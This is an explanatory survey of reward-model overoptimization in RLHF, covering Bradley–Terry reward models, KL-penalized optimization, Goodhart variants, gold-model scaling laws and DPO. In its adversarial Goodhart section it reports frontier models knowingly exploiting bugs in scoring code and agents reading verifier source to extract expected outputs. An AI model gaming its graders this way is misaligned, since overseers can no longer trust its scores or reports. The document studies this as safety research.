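# Pessimism from offline reinforcement learning as a defence against reward-model overoptimization

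## Reward models, policy optimization and fixed preference data

Reward-model overoptimization occurs when a developer trains a language model to score well on a learned measure of answer quality and, past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Offline reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how to act from a fixed set of records, has a remedy for a closely related failure, supported by proofs. This remedy, called pessimism, ranks options by a lower bound on their value instead of by the best estimate. Whether it carries over to language models depends on how well the two problems match.

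Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025): train a language model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT. Lambert describes it as now one part of a longer process that also includes imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. Learned reward models matter most where nobody can write such a program, for instance to judge tone or the quality of a summary.

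### From comparisons to a score

Asking people which of two answers is better is often easier than getting an expert to write a good one, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. So the raw material of a reward model is comparisons. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the template for much later work, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, showed labellers between four and nine responses to the same prompt and had them rank the lot. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the data are noisy, and any model of them has to allow for that. (The judge need not be human. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same pipeline with either a person or a scoring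 model supplying the preferences.)

The usual way to turn noisy choices into a number is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has some underlying reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and that the chance of a labeller preferring one response to another depends on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

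With a gap of zero the choice is a coin flip. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. The developer then takes a neural network $r_\phi$, typically a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, and adjusts its parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. That means minimizing

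$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ the response that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it.

That formula depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every possible answer to one prompt does not change the loss. In general, $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + f(x)$ fit the data equally well for any function $f$ of the prompt. So if a reward model gives 12 to a poem and 2 to a piece of tax advice, written in response to different prompts, it does not follow that the poem is the better answer.

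Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions which differ only by a per-prompt constant imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy under the usual training objective, so the choice of constant is harmless for training. To make the scale easier to read, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero, but a single global shift leaves the per-prompt offsets in place. The error in a score can therefore be defined only relative to another response to the same prompt, which complicates putting a lower bound on the score.

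The Bradley–Terry model also cannot represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) accept this restriction for simplicity in *The Importance of Online Data*.

From here on, *proxy reward* means the score that the fitted model outputs, and *true reward* means the quality that the designers want. The two differ even before a policy is optimized. Part of the difference is estimation error, because the model was fitted to a limited number of comparisons. The rest comes from the labellers, whose choices may not reflect what the designers want. More data of the same kind reduces the estimation error but doesn't correct the error from the labellers.

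### Two ways to optimize

A *policy*, in this setting, is a language model regarded as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before optimization, usually the one that came out of training on human-written demonstrations. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

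where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward and

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full), the average log-ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old one's. In practice the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, the training code subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio for that response, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) nudges the parameters towards responses that came out ahead. Then the loop repeats with fresh responses.

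The KL term has two jobs, according to *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing Reddit posts. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single type of answer, and it keeps the outputs near those that the reward model saw in training. How hard it pulls depends on $\beta$. The objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

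which takes the reference policy and reweights each response by its exponentiated score. Suppose two responses are equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1. At $\beta = 1$ the optimized policy produces the higher-scoring one about 2.7 times as often. At $\beta = 0.1$ the factor is about 22,000. If the score difference was a mistake, a small $\beta$ turns it into near-certainty. (The formula also shows why per-prompt constants drop out: adding $f(x)$ multiplies every response's weight by the same amount.) Rafailov and colleagues run this equation backwards, writing the reward in terms of the policy and fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. Their method, direct preference optimization or DPO, needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

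The other way to optimize leaves the language model's parameters alone. In *best-of-n sampling* the reference policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, the reward model scores all of them, and the user gets the top one. It is simple and expensive, as every query costs $n$ generations. It also changes the distribution of answers by a known amount. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula

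$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which comes to roughly 6 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) for $n = 1{,}000$ and only about 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. Selection among $n$ draws can never make any response more than $n$ times as likely as it was before. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling built in, and a long run with a weak penalty can make common what the reference policy almost never wrote.

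### When a higher score stops helping

Either procedure raises the proxy reward, and at first the true reward usually rises too. *Overoptimization* occurs when optimization continues past the point where the true reward starts to fall. Gao and colleagues treat it as a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Researchers on the summarization project observed it when they trained a series of policies against one reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and had labellers compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to the labellers' preferences.

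A bias toward longer answers is a familiar example. In the same summarization project, labellers edited summaries to improve them. When the edits also made a summary shorter, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) traces the bias to the human comparisons in the training data, where annotators may unconsciously associate longer answers with more comprehensive ones. The reward model then learns to treat length as a sign of quality.

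Policy optimization quickly exploits a reward model's bias toward longer responses. Singhal and Xu (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied RLHF in three settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer responses. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the downstream improvement over the initial model. This result raises doubts about the evaluations as well as the reward models. Either people really did want longer answers, or the evaluations had the same length bias as the reward. Some extra length probably is useful, because a fuller answer covers more. When responses get longer without getting better, the proxy reward rises but the true reward does not. This becomes overoptimization in the strict sense once the padding makes an answer worse than a shorter one would have been.

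### Preference data as an offline problem

In reinforcement learning, a system normally learns by trying actions, seeing the rewards and adjusting. In offline reinforcement learning, as Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the algorithm instead receives a static dataset of states, actions and rewards, collected by an earlier *behaviour policy*. It has to produce the best policy it can from this dataset, without interacting further with the environment. One of their examples is medical treatment, where hospital records show what doctors did for which patients, but a partly trained program would not be allowed to experiment on new patients.

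A policy can improve on the recorded behaviour only by acting differently. Its designers must therefore estimate the results of actions that appear rarely or never in the data, where estimates are least accurate. Maximization makes this worse, because the action that looks best among many poorly known ones is often one whose value has been overestimated. An online learner would try the action, observe the result and correct its estimate, but an offline learner cannot collect the new data it would need to do so.

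Something similar happens with a reward model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) makes the connection explicit and treats RLHF as a contextual bandit, a decision problem with a single step. The terms translate as follows.

| Offline reinforcement learning | Training on human preferences |
|---|---|
| State | Prompt |
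| Action | A complete response |
| Policy | The language model |
| Fixed dataset | The set of human comparisons |
| Behaviour policy | Whichever models wrote the compared responses |
| Recorded reward | None, only which response won |

The language-model version is easier in one respect, because errors can't compound in a single-step problem. In a problem with many steps, one error can lead the policy into unfamiliar states where it makes more errors. Levine and colleagues cite a bound under which the number of mistakes can grow with the square of the number of steps, even for a policy trained on perfect examples. There is also no need to learn how the environment behaves, since the result of appending a token to a text is known, so only the reward is unknown. However, the set of possible actions is every text the model could write, and any dataset covers only a tiny fraction of them.

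As the last row of the table shows, offline reinforcement learning usually starts from numerical rewards, whereas preference data contain only rankings. Proofs that assume numerical rewards therefore need reworking before they apply to preference data.

A bigger mismatch is that the problem here is offline only with respect to the reward. During reinforcement learning, a language model writes as many new responses as the developer can pay for, which is why Song and colleagues class PPO-style training as an *online* method. But the scores for those responses come from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, for example, used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The new responses add no information about human preferences, so a response that the reward model overrates will stay overrated however often the policy produces it. The developer still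 needs new responses to measure how far the policy has moved, because the KL divergence is an average over the new policy's own outputs.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback stops being offline when someone collects new preference labels. Ouyang and colleagues note that reward modelling and reinforcement learning can alternate indefinitely, with new comparisons drawn from the current best policy, although most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The summarization project collected labels in large batches and retrained between them. Theory for fixed data applies between batches, which is also when overoptimization sets in.

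The reference policy and the behaviour policy may also be different models. The KL term measures distance from the reference policy, but the reward model's accuracy depends on distance from the data, so a policy can stay near its reference and still write responses unlike any that labellers judged. The two distances coincide if the reference policy wrote the compared responses, but often it did not. For example, the public dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used contains responses from a language model they could not identify, so they built a substitute reference by training on the preferred responses.

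The guarantees for pessimism depend on how well the data represent the responses of some good policy, and on whether the claimed margin of error contains the actual error. For their main results, Zhu and colleagues also assume that the true reward is a linear function of features known in advance. Developers have built defences that look pessimistic, such as taking the lowest score from several reward models or penalizing responses on which those models disagree, but the guarantees apply to these defences only where their conditions hold.

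## Four ways a proxy fails under optimization

A reward model can overrate a response for several reasons, and a defence against one may not work against another. Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms in a forum post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, on 30 December 2017. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, gave each one a simple mathematical model and split several into subtypes. In their set-up, someone cannot observe the goal they care about, so they accept only options that score above a threshold on a proxy. For language models, the options are responses, the goal is the true reward, and raising the threshold resembles drawing more responses in best-of-n sampling. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimization breaks the statistical relationship between the proxy and the goal.

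### Regressional Goodhart

Selecting responses with high proxy scores also favours responses that the proxy overrates. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, and a reward model fitted to a limited number of noisy comparisons scores one slightly too high and the other slightly too low. Best-of-n sampling then returns the overrated one. The scores of selected responses are therefore too high on average, even if the errors average to zero over all responses.

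The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let the true reward $R$ be normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma_R^2$, and let the proxy be $\hat R = R + Z$, where the error $Z$ is independent of $R$ and normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma_Z^2$. For a response with score $\hat r$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(r \mid \hat r) \;\propto\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{r^2}{2\sigma_R^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat r - r)^2}{2\sigma_Z^2}\right)$$

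The exponent is quadratic in $r$, so this distribution is normal and its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives $r/\sigma_R^2 = (\hat r - r)/\sigma_Z^2$, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \hat R = \hat r] = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_Z^2}\,\hat r$$

If the true reward and the error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a proxy score of 3 predicts a true reward of 1.5. If the error has nine times the variance of the true reward, the same score predicts 0.3.

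The fraction is always positive, however, so the expected true reward keeps rising with the proxy. The highest-scoring response is still the best choice, but the gain is smaller than the proxy predicts. Gao and colleagues derive a slightly more general version and likewise conclude that if true reward falls, either the errors violate these assumptions or another mechanism is at work. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional variant as the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule corrects the estimate. The correction multiplies every score by the same fraction, so it makes the forecast more accurate but leaves the ranking, and therefore the policy, unchanged.

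The result does depend on the assumptions. Suppose the true reward has variance 1, and so do the errors on 99% of responses, but the errors on the remaining 1% have variance 100. A score of 3 still predicts a true reward of about 1.5, because it usually comes from the accurate majority. A score of 8 almost always comes from the inaccurate 1%, and it predicts less than 0.1. A developer who knew which responses belonged to that 1% could discount them and leave the others alone, which is the hope behind penalties for uncertainty. (With sufficiently heavy-tailed errors, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves, the expected true reward falls all the way back to its unoptimized average.)

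Correlation between the error and the true reward cannot produce overoptimization if the two are jointly normal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) keeps both normal but gives them a covariance $c$. If the true reward has variance $a$ and the error has variance $b$, the slope of expected true reward against proxy score becomes $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$. The slope is positive whenever $a$ exceeds $b$, although at extreme scores the proxy becomes nearly useless for telling better responses from worse ones. With $a=1$, $b=4$ and $c=-1.5$, the slope is $-0.25$, so a higher score predicts a worse answer and optimizing the proxy would make answers worse from the start. Jointly normal variables always give a straight line, whereas overoptimization requires expected true reward to rise and then fall as the proxy score increases.

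### Extremal Goodhart

In the extremal variant, optimization pushes responses into a region where the proxy relates to the goal differently than it did in the data. One of the two causes Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish is an oversimplified model that fits well enough where there were observations. Suppose the quality of an answer is $10x - x^2$, where $x$ is its length in hundreds of words, and labellers gave noiseless scores only to answers of under a hundred words. A straight line fits those scores closely, but it predicts a quality of about 90 for a 1,000-word answer, whose actual quality is zero.

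The other cause is a change of regime, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. A reward model that processed only the first 2,000 tokens of a response would have a similar limit, since nothing after that point could lower the score.

Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces regressional error by averaging out noise, but it does not correct extremal error. For example, if the labels compare only short answers, another million of them would not reveal that long answers are bad. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Gao and colleagues expect extremal error to account for most of the decline in true reward in their experiments.

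### Causal Goodhart

A feature can predict quality without causing it, as length does when informative answers tend to be both long and good. A policy can then exploit a reward model's length bias by adding words without adding information. Manheim and Garrabrant define causal Goodhart as the case where intervening on a system changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Their simplest example is a teacher who raises test scores by altering the grades.

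One can test for causal failure by comparing the effect of selecting long answers with the effect of making answers longer. The longest of the reference policy's unedited answers should be better than average, because length still correlates with quality among them. If padding ordinary answers raises their scores but not their quality, the failure is causal. The edited summaries in OpenAI's summarization project, which the reward model scored too low when they were shorter, come close to such a test.

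For language models, this variant is hard to separate from the extremal one. The exact solution of the KL-penalized objective only reweights responses that the reference policy could already produce, which is selection. But with a weak penalty, the reweighting can make heavily padded answers common, and among those answers the link between length and information no longer holds. Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate both variants.

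### Adversarial Goodhart

Unlike the failures above, adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with different goals, whose actions break the relationship between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent has its own goal and exploits its knowledge of how the other party will select. For example, a company that learned which reward model a developer used could publish example answers that scored highly and also promoted its products. In a *cobra effect*, the incentive itself creates the conflict. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

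An adversarial agent may work through any of the other three mechanisms, so statistics alone cannot identify adversarial failure. Reinforcement learning can also find a reward model's flaws by trial and error, and the resulting policy need not represent the reward model at all. A better test is therefore whether the exploit depends on what the agent knows about the grader. If the exploit changes when the agent is told that a different grader will score its work, the failure is adversarial.

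In 2022 Gao and colleagues set this variant aside because they considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies. That reason no longer holds for the strongest models. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code to get impossibly high scores. When asked about this behaviour, the models showed that they knew users did not want it. In one of METR's tests, the cheating rate was 80% both under the original prompt and when the prompt asked the model not to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, reproduces these results. MIRI considers many of the 2026 cases deliberate. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

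When a model knowingly works around its grader, the failure counts as adversarial, most plausibly as a cobra effect. A cobra effect requires only an agent that has learned to pursue the score, not one with a hidden long-term goal. However, the evidence mostly concerns programs that check results rather than learned reward models.

The label can also be applied too broadly. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies it to an agent that reads the verifier's source code to extract the expected outputs, which fits. But it also applies the label to a chatbot that has learned to be agreeable, treating the training signal as the adversary. On that reading, almost any model trained on a reward would qualify. A forum critique, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, had already objected that the category was too broad to be useful.

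A defence based on lower bounds depends less on the agent's intent than on whether the grader stays fixed. A bound that holds for every response also holds for responses chosen to deceive, but it fails if the agent can alter the scoring code or influence the labels. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) similarly distinguishes agents that game a fixed evaluation system from agents that degrade it by producing work that is harder to assess. The paper has proofs about the first kind of agent and only conjectures about the second.

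### Two formal results on imperfect proxies

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that depend on only some of the $L$ attributes of the world that a person cares about, when limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. One example is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100.

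Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total utility of 17.6. A system that maximizes only revenue and engagement shifts resources towards them. Total utility first rises, reaching 20 when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to about 14 when diversity and well-being reach zero. This rise and fall is the pattern of overoptimization, and it can occur even when the proxy measures the attributes it includes without noise or error.

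Here the floor at zero limits the damage. In the general theorem, fully optimizing any such proxy drives utility below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem also requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least $u$ must be compact for every $u$.) It might apply to a reward model that ignored factual accuracy, but not to one that gave accuracy even a small weight, though such a model could still do badly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the failure disappears if the system holds every omitted attribute constant. A KL penalty has a similar purpose, but it limits changes in probabilities rather than in any particular attribute.

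Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy is safe whatever route the optimization takes. They define two reward functions as *hackable* on a set of policies if some change of policy raises the expected value of one and lowers that of the other:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

This can happen even when the proxy ranks every individual response correctly. Suppose a bad, a fair and a good answer have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy rewards of 0, 2 and 3. A policy that always gives the fair answer has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 2. A policy that gives the good answer half the time and the bad answer half the time averages 1.5 on both. Moving from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

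Skalse and colleagues prove that, on the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does or if either reward is constant. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Unless two non-constant linear functions increase in the same direction, some small step raises one and lowers the other. The result also holds for nearly optimal policies, because any set with some volume in policy space allows such steps.

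Finite sets of policies, by contrast, always have some useful unhackable proxy. For a robot that either cleans or skips each of three equally important rooms, a proxy that rewards only two of the rooms is unhackable, but a proxy that rewards only one is hackable. So an omission that would make a proxy fail under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumptions can be harmless here.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions and does not cover every set of policies that a developer might search. The distributions over texts that a neural network can represent have no volume in the space of all such distributions, so the impossibility result does not strictly apply to them. Hackability also means only that a harmful step exists, and Skalse and colleagues stress that optimization may never take it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical threshold, under which reward hacking occurs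 when the optimized policy has a lower true reward than the reference policy it started from. This threshold misses some overoptimization, since a policy's true reward can fall well below its peak and still exceed that of the reference policy.

### What the taxonomy cannot predict

None of this lets a developer calculate when to stop optimizing. Manheim and Garrabrant name mechanisms, but they give no rate at which the true reward declines, no bound on the loss and no algorithm that limits it. Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe their distinctions as useful but not fully formalized. Even the regressional formula requires the variance of the error, which can't be measured without some access to the true reward. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) classify exploits by whether they target surface features, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator or the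 surrounding software. Their scheme is easier to apply to a transcript, but it doesn't predict any quantities either.

The four variants are more useful for ruling out remedies. Averaging out label noise cannot correct the error from fitting a straight line to a curve, and a penalty on uncertain scores is unlikely to correct a bias that all the labellers share.

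## How overoptimization was measured

Measuring overoptimization with human labellers is expensive, because neighbouring policies differ so little in quality that telling them apart takes many labels. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model instead of human labellers, so they could trace how true reward rises and falls during optimization and fit formulas to the curves. Researchers later tested ensembles of reward models with the same setup.

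### The gold-model design

The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues used a policy to generate 100,000 pairs of responses, each pair to the same prompt, and labelled the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside 10% of these comparisons for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

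The response with the higher gold score always won, so the labels contained no noise. The proxies still made mistakes because they had limited data and were all smaller than the gold model. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the proxy's top choice among 10 responses was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Its top choice among 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, with scores of 0.95 and 0.55. The gold score is erratic on single prompts, but its average over many prompts rises and then falls smoothly as the number of responses grows.

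### Two curves and their peaks

KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by its square root, $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. Two formulas fitted the average gold score:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from the fit and differ between the two methods. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the weight on the KL penalty.) The peak lies where the derivative is zero. For best-of-n,

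$$\alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right)$$

Substituting these distances back into the formulas gives the height of each peak.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $\exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ |
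| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta\exp(\alpha/\beta - 1)$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 2 times the peak distance | about 2.7 times the peak distance |

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/(2\beta)$ as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for instance, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples. The peak for reinforcement learning is much harder to estimate because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. With $\alpha = 1$, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 20. A modest error in the fit could therefore make a developer stop training far too early or far too late.

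The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right near $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$, which fixes this, but the new formula extrapolated worse. Both formulas describe the data but have no derivation.

Larger proxies led to less overoptimization. In the reinforcement learning runs, the same value of $\alpha$ fit every proxy size, and $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxies grew. A larger policy did not make overoptimization worse, though the experiments covered only two policy sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

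Reinforcement learning required a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Some of that divergence may have come from changes to the policy that affected neither the gold score nor the proxy score. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. A KL value that is safe for best-of-n is therefore a poor guide to when to stop PPO.

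### An advance prediction

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to existing data, because they could not have chosen it to suit results they did not yet have.

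The formula depends on $d$, which the sixty-fold increase in samples raised only from 2.4 to 3.2, so the test covered a narrow range. The reinforcement learning formula was tested less rigorously. Its coefficients, fitted at low KL, also fit the data at higher KL, but its form was not fixed before those data were available.

### Reading the coefficients as Goodhart effects

In the simplest regressional case, gold scores grow linearly with $d$ if proxy scores do, but with a smaller slope. Gao and colleagues therefore interpret the difference between the proxy's slope and $\alpha$ as the amount of regressional Goodhart. They attribute the $\beta$ term mostly to extremal Goodhart because it bends the curve downwards, which independent normal errors cannot do. On this reading, the fall in $\beta$ with proxy size means that larger reward models are more robust.

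This interpretation came after the fit, and none of the experiments tested it independently. It has at least three weaknesses.

First, it needs a well-defined slope for the proxy score. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory formula for proxy scores, and a straight line fitted the best-of-n data poorly.

The split between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in the reinforcement learning formula also depends on the unit of measurement. Measuring KL in bits instead of nats multiplies every $d$ by the same constant, and the logarithm turns that constant into an extra term that joins $\alpha$. The curve is unchanged, but part of what counted as regressional Goodhart now counts as extremal. (The best-of-n formula does not have this problem.)

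In best-of-n, the candidate responses all come from the initial policy, so only selection shifts the distribution. A small share of badly misjudged responses could produce the same decline through noise alone.

A direct test would vary which kinds of responses are compared. Extra comparisons between ordinary responses should mainly reduce regressional error, while extra comparisons between heavily optimized responses should reduce extremal error. Gao and colleagues varied the amount of comparison data but not its source, and found that the coefficients changed less cleanly with the amount of data than with model size.

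### KL penalties and repeated rounds

Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. In a separate set, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty and found that its strength did not change the gold score at a given KL. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller KL, much as stopping the run early would have. It also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. They caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how much the policy changes at each update, which slows its drift from the starting point even without an explicit penalty.

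They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model between rounds. Suppose $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, the distances add up, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same throughout. The total gold score is then

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Over the same distance, $k$ rounds gain $\beta d\log k$ more than a single round. The formula also puts the peak $k$ times further out and $k$ times higher, which cannot continue indefinitely as $k$ grows. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, but they did not test it.

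### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO overoptimizes even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same kind of data. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries, with seven settings of the KL weight, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

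Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with a weak KL constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The smallest models deteriorated almost immediately, but the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. For DPO and SLiC, a model's accuracy at predicting the preferences had little or no correlation with its win rate, so accuracy could not be used to detect the decline.

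Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in $d$, the form they had used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The experiment therefore supports a rise and then a fall in win rate, but gives no reason to prefer the logarithmic formula to the quadratic in $d$.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose one labeller prefers answer A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has judged C. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the new policy also gives them equal probability, whether that is 50% each or 1% each with the other 98% on C. In a toy problem with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences not in the data.

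They also offer an explanation from offline reinforcement learning. If each token is a separate action, the model's next-token scores act as estimates of future reward. The estimate for a partial text then depends on the estimates for every possible next token, including tokens that never followed it in the data. When the KL weight is small, the most overestimated continuation has the most influence. Errors can then compound from token to token, even though DPO treats each response as a single action. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not test it in isolation.

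### Whether reward grows with the square root of KL

Both of the 2022 formulas build on the observation that reward grows roughly with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ before the proxy's errors take over. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, claim to disprove that scaling. They start from the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective, which can be rearranged to give the reward:

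$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \lambda\log Z(x)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the weight on the KL penalty and $Z(x)$ is a normalizing constant. Averaging this equation over the optimized policy's responses, then over the reference policy's, and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r] = \lambda\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)\big]$$

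The identity is exact, but it is consistent with square-root growth because $\lambda$ also changes along the curve. If rewards under the reference policy are normal with variance $\sigma^2$, both divergences equal $\sigma^2/(2\lambda^2)$ and the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, which is the square-root law.

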